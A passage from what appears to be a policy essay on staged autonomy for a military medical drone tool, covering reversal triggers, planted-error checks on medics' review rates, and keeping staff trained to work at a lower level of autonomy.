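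If the answers support the change, the project should raise one function at a time, in stated conditions and with an end date. It can begin with a person reviewing every case and reduce the review only after seeing the results, as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals. The approval should also state what would reverse it:

- an error rate or catch rate outside the range that the official accepted
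- a software update, a new kind of casualty or a new area that the tests didn't cover
- a use or a recipient that the approval doesn't name
- a workload that leaves too little time for the review
- the loss of the radio link, or of the person with the power to stop the function

The project should decide in advance how many errors to plant and what result would lower the tool's level of autonomy, so that nobody can explain away a bad result. Suppose it approved the tool when medics were catching 50% of errors, and it then plants 25 errors every three months. If the true rate is still 50%, medics will catch seven or fewer only about 2% of the time, so a result that low would be a reasonable trigger for lowering the level until somebody finds the cause.

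A medic or commander who sees something wrong should be able to lower the level of autonomy immediately, but raising it again should need the same approval as it did originally. People must also still be able to work at the lower level. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether the operator is ready to take over if the system breaks down in the middle of an operation. If the army has cut the number of medics because the drone was dispatching vehicles by itself, there may be nobody left to approve each dispatch. The project should therefore keep enough staff for the lower level and have them practise working at it regularly.
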